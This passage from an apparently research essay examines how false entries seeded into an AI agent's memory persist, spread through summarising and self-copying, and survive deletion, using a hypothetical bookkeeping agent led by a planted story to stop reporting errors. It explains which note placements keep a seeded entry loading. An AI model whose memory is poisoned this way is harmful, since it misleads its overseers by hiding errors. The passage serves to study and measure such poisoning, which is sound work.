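Whether an inserted passage gets crowded out depends on the software. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes runs in which a model repeatedly continued its own text and the experimenters inserted a passage partway through. When the software dropped the oldest text, the passage was gone within 10 to 15 steps, and even at high doses its effect lasted in only about 15% of runs. When the software kept everything, a passage of 1,500 tokens had a lasting effect in 51% of runs. Longer passages did not raise that share, which was 32% at 2,000 tokens and 41% at 3,000. The 15% figure therefore reflects a limit on memory more than any resistance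 in the model.

Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of the index, so where the agent adds notes would matter in the same way. If it adds them at the top, they will eventually push the seeded entry past line 200, where it stays in the file but no longer loads. If it adds them at the bottom, a seeded entry near the top will load indefinitely, while newer notes that contradict it may not load.

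### Rewriting and copying

Lam and colleagues warn that an agent can gradually distort facts by repeatedly summarising its notes. The bookkeeping agent might shorten its story about 12 March to "the director reacts badly to reports of errors", and later to "avoid reporting errors". The final version would lack the details but could have a stronger effect. The difference between Sonnet 5's notes and its transcripts shows that a summary can have much more influence than the full record.

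Dabas and colleagues also tested three memory systems that saved the user's habits from conversation, often without the personal context behind them. Settings got worse less often than when the researchers supplied the memories directly (71% to 73% versus 80% for Gemini, and 35% to 41% versus 50% for GPT-5.4). Such systems may lose or fail to retrieve some entries, which would offset the effect of the missing context.

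An entry can also spread if the agent repeats it in new notes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a store to which an agent could only add records. At each step the agent retrieved some of them, answered a question and saved its answer. If *f* is the share of false records, *n* the number of records and *G* the chance that the next one is false, the average change per step is:

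change in *f* = (*G* − *f*)/*n*

The false share rises when *G* is greater than *f* and falls when *G* is smaller. Suppose four of the bookkeeping agent's 20 notes repeat the story about 12 March. If each new note has a 5% chance of repeating it, then after another 100 notes about nine of the 120 will repeat it, and the share will have fallen from 20% to 7.5%. If the chance is 60%, the share will rise to 53%. In practice *G* is not constant, because an agent that retrieves more false records is more likely to copy them.

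This feedback pushed the stores to extremes. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly clean ones, and eight in between. An average would describe almost none of these runs, so an experimenter who runs a seeded agent for several simulated months needs many runs and should report the distribution of outcomes.

Chen and colleagues also tested remedies. A fixed number of verified records helped more early than late. Accepting new records only if they agreed with the store made things worse when most of the store was already false, because the check then rejected true records. Labeling records by source made no difference unless the source helped indicate which records were true.

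These rates can't predict what a real agent would do. The software mostly picked records at random. Many real systems choose them by similarity to the question, and doing so changed the share of stores that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. The agent's own knowledge also mattered. In a test with real facts, when every retrieved record was false, the agent copied the error 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best. It knows nothing about 12 March, so it might copy that story even more often.

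### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a seeded entry completely reverses the experiment if the agent has written nothing since, whereas debriefing a person can't guarantee a complete reversal. If the agent has written notes in the meantime, they may contain the story, or a lesson drawn from it, in different words.

Such notes might repeat the story without presenting it as fact. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) studied news articles rather than agent memory. Four models wrote articles from a mix of accurate and inaccurate reports, and in some runs each round's articles became part of the material for the next. By the fifth round, this reuse had raised the share of articles containing a complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing one by 8.3 points. Some of the false claims remained in the articles as reports attributed to other people.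 A later note in the agent's memory might likewise say that the director "reportedly" ended a project over an error, which is more cautious but still passes the claim on to the next session.

Liu also removed false details from the returned articles where possible. Later articles repeated the errors nearly as often, because half of the material in each round still came from outside sources that gave the false version. By analogy, deleting the original entry from an agent's memory may have little effect if several later notes repeat it, or if the agent has copied the entry's lesson into a procedure manual kept outside the memory store.

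An experimenter could measure what deletion leaves behind by making three copies of the bookkeeping agent after a month's work. The first copy would keep the seeded entry, the second would lose only that entry, and the third would have its store and all other files restored to their state before the seeding. If the second copy still omitted double payments more often than the third, the likely cause would be what the agent itself wrote during the month. A month of ordinary notes can also change an agent's behaviour, so to confirm the cause, the experimenter would need another agent that had worked through the same month without the seeded entry.
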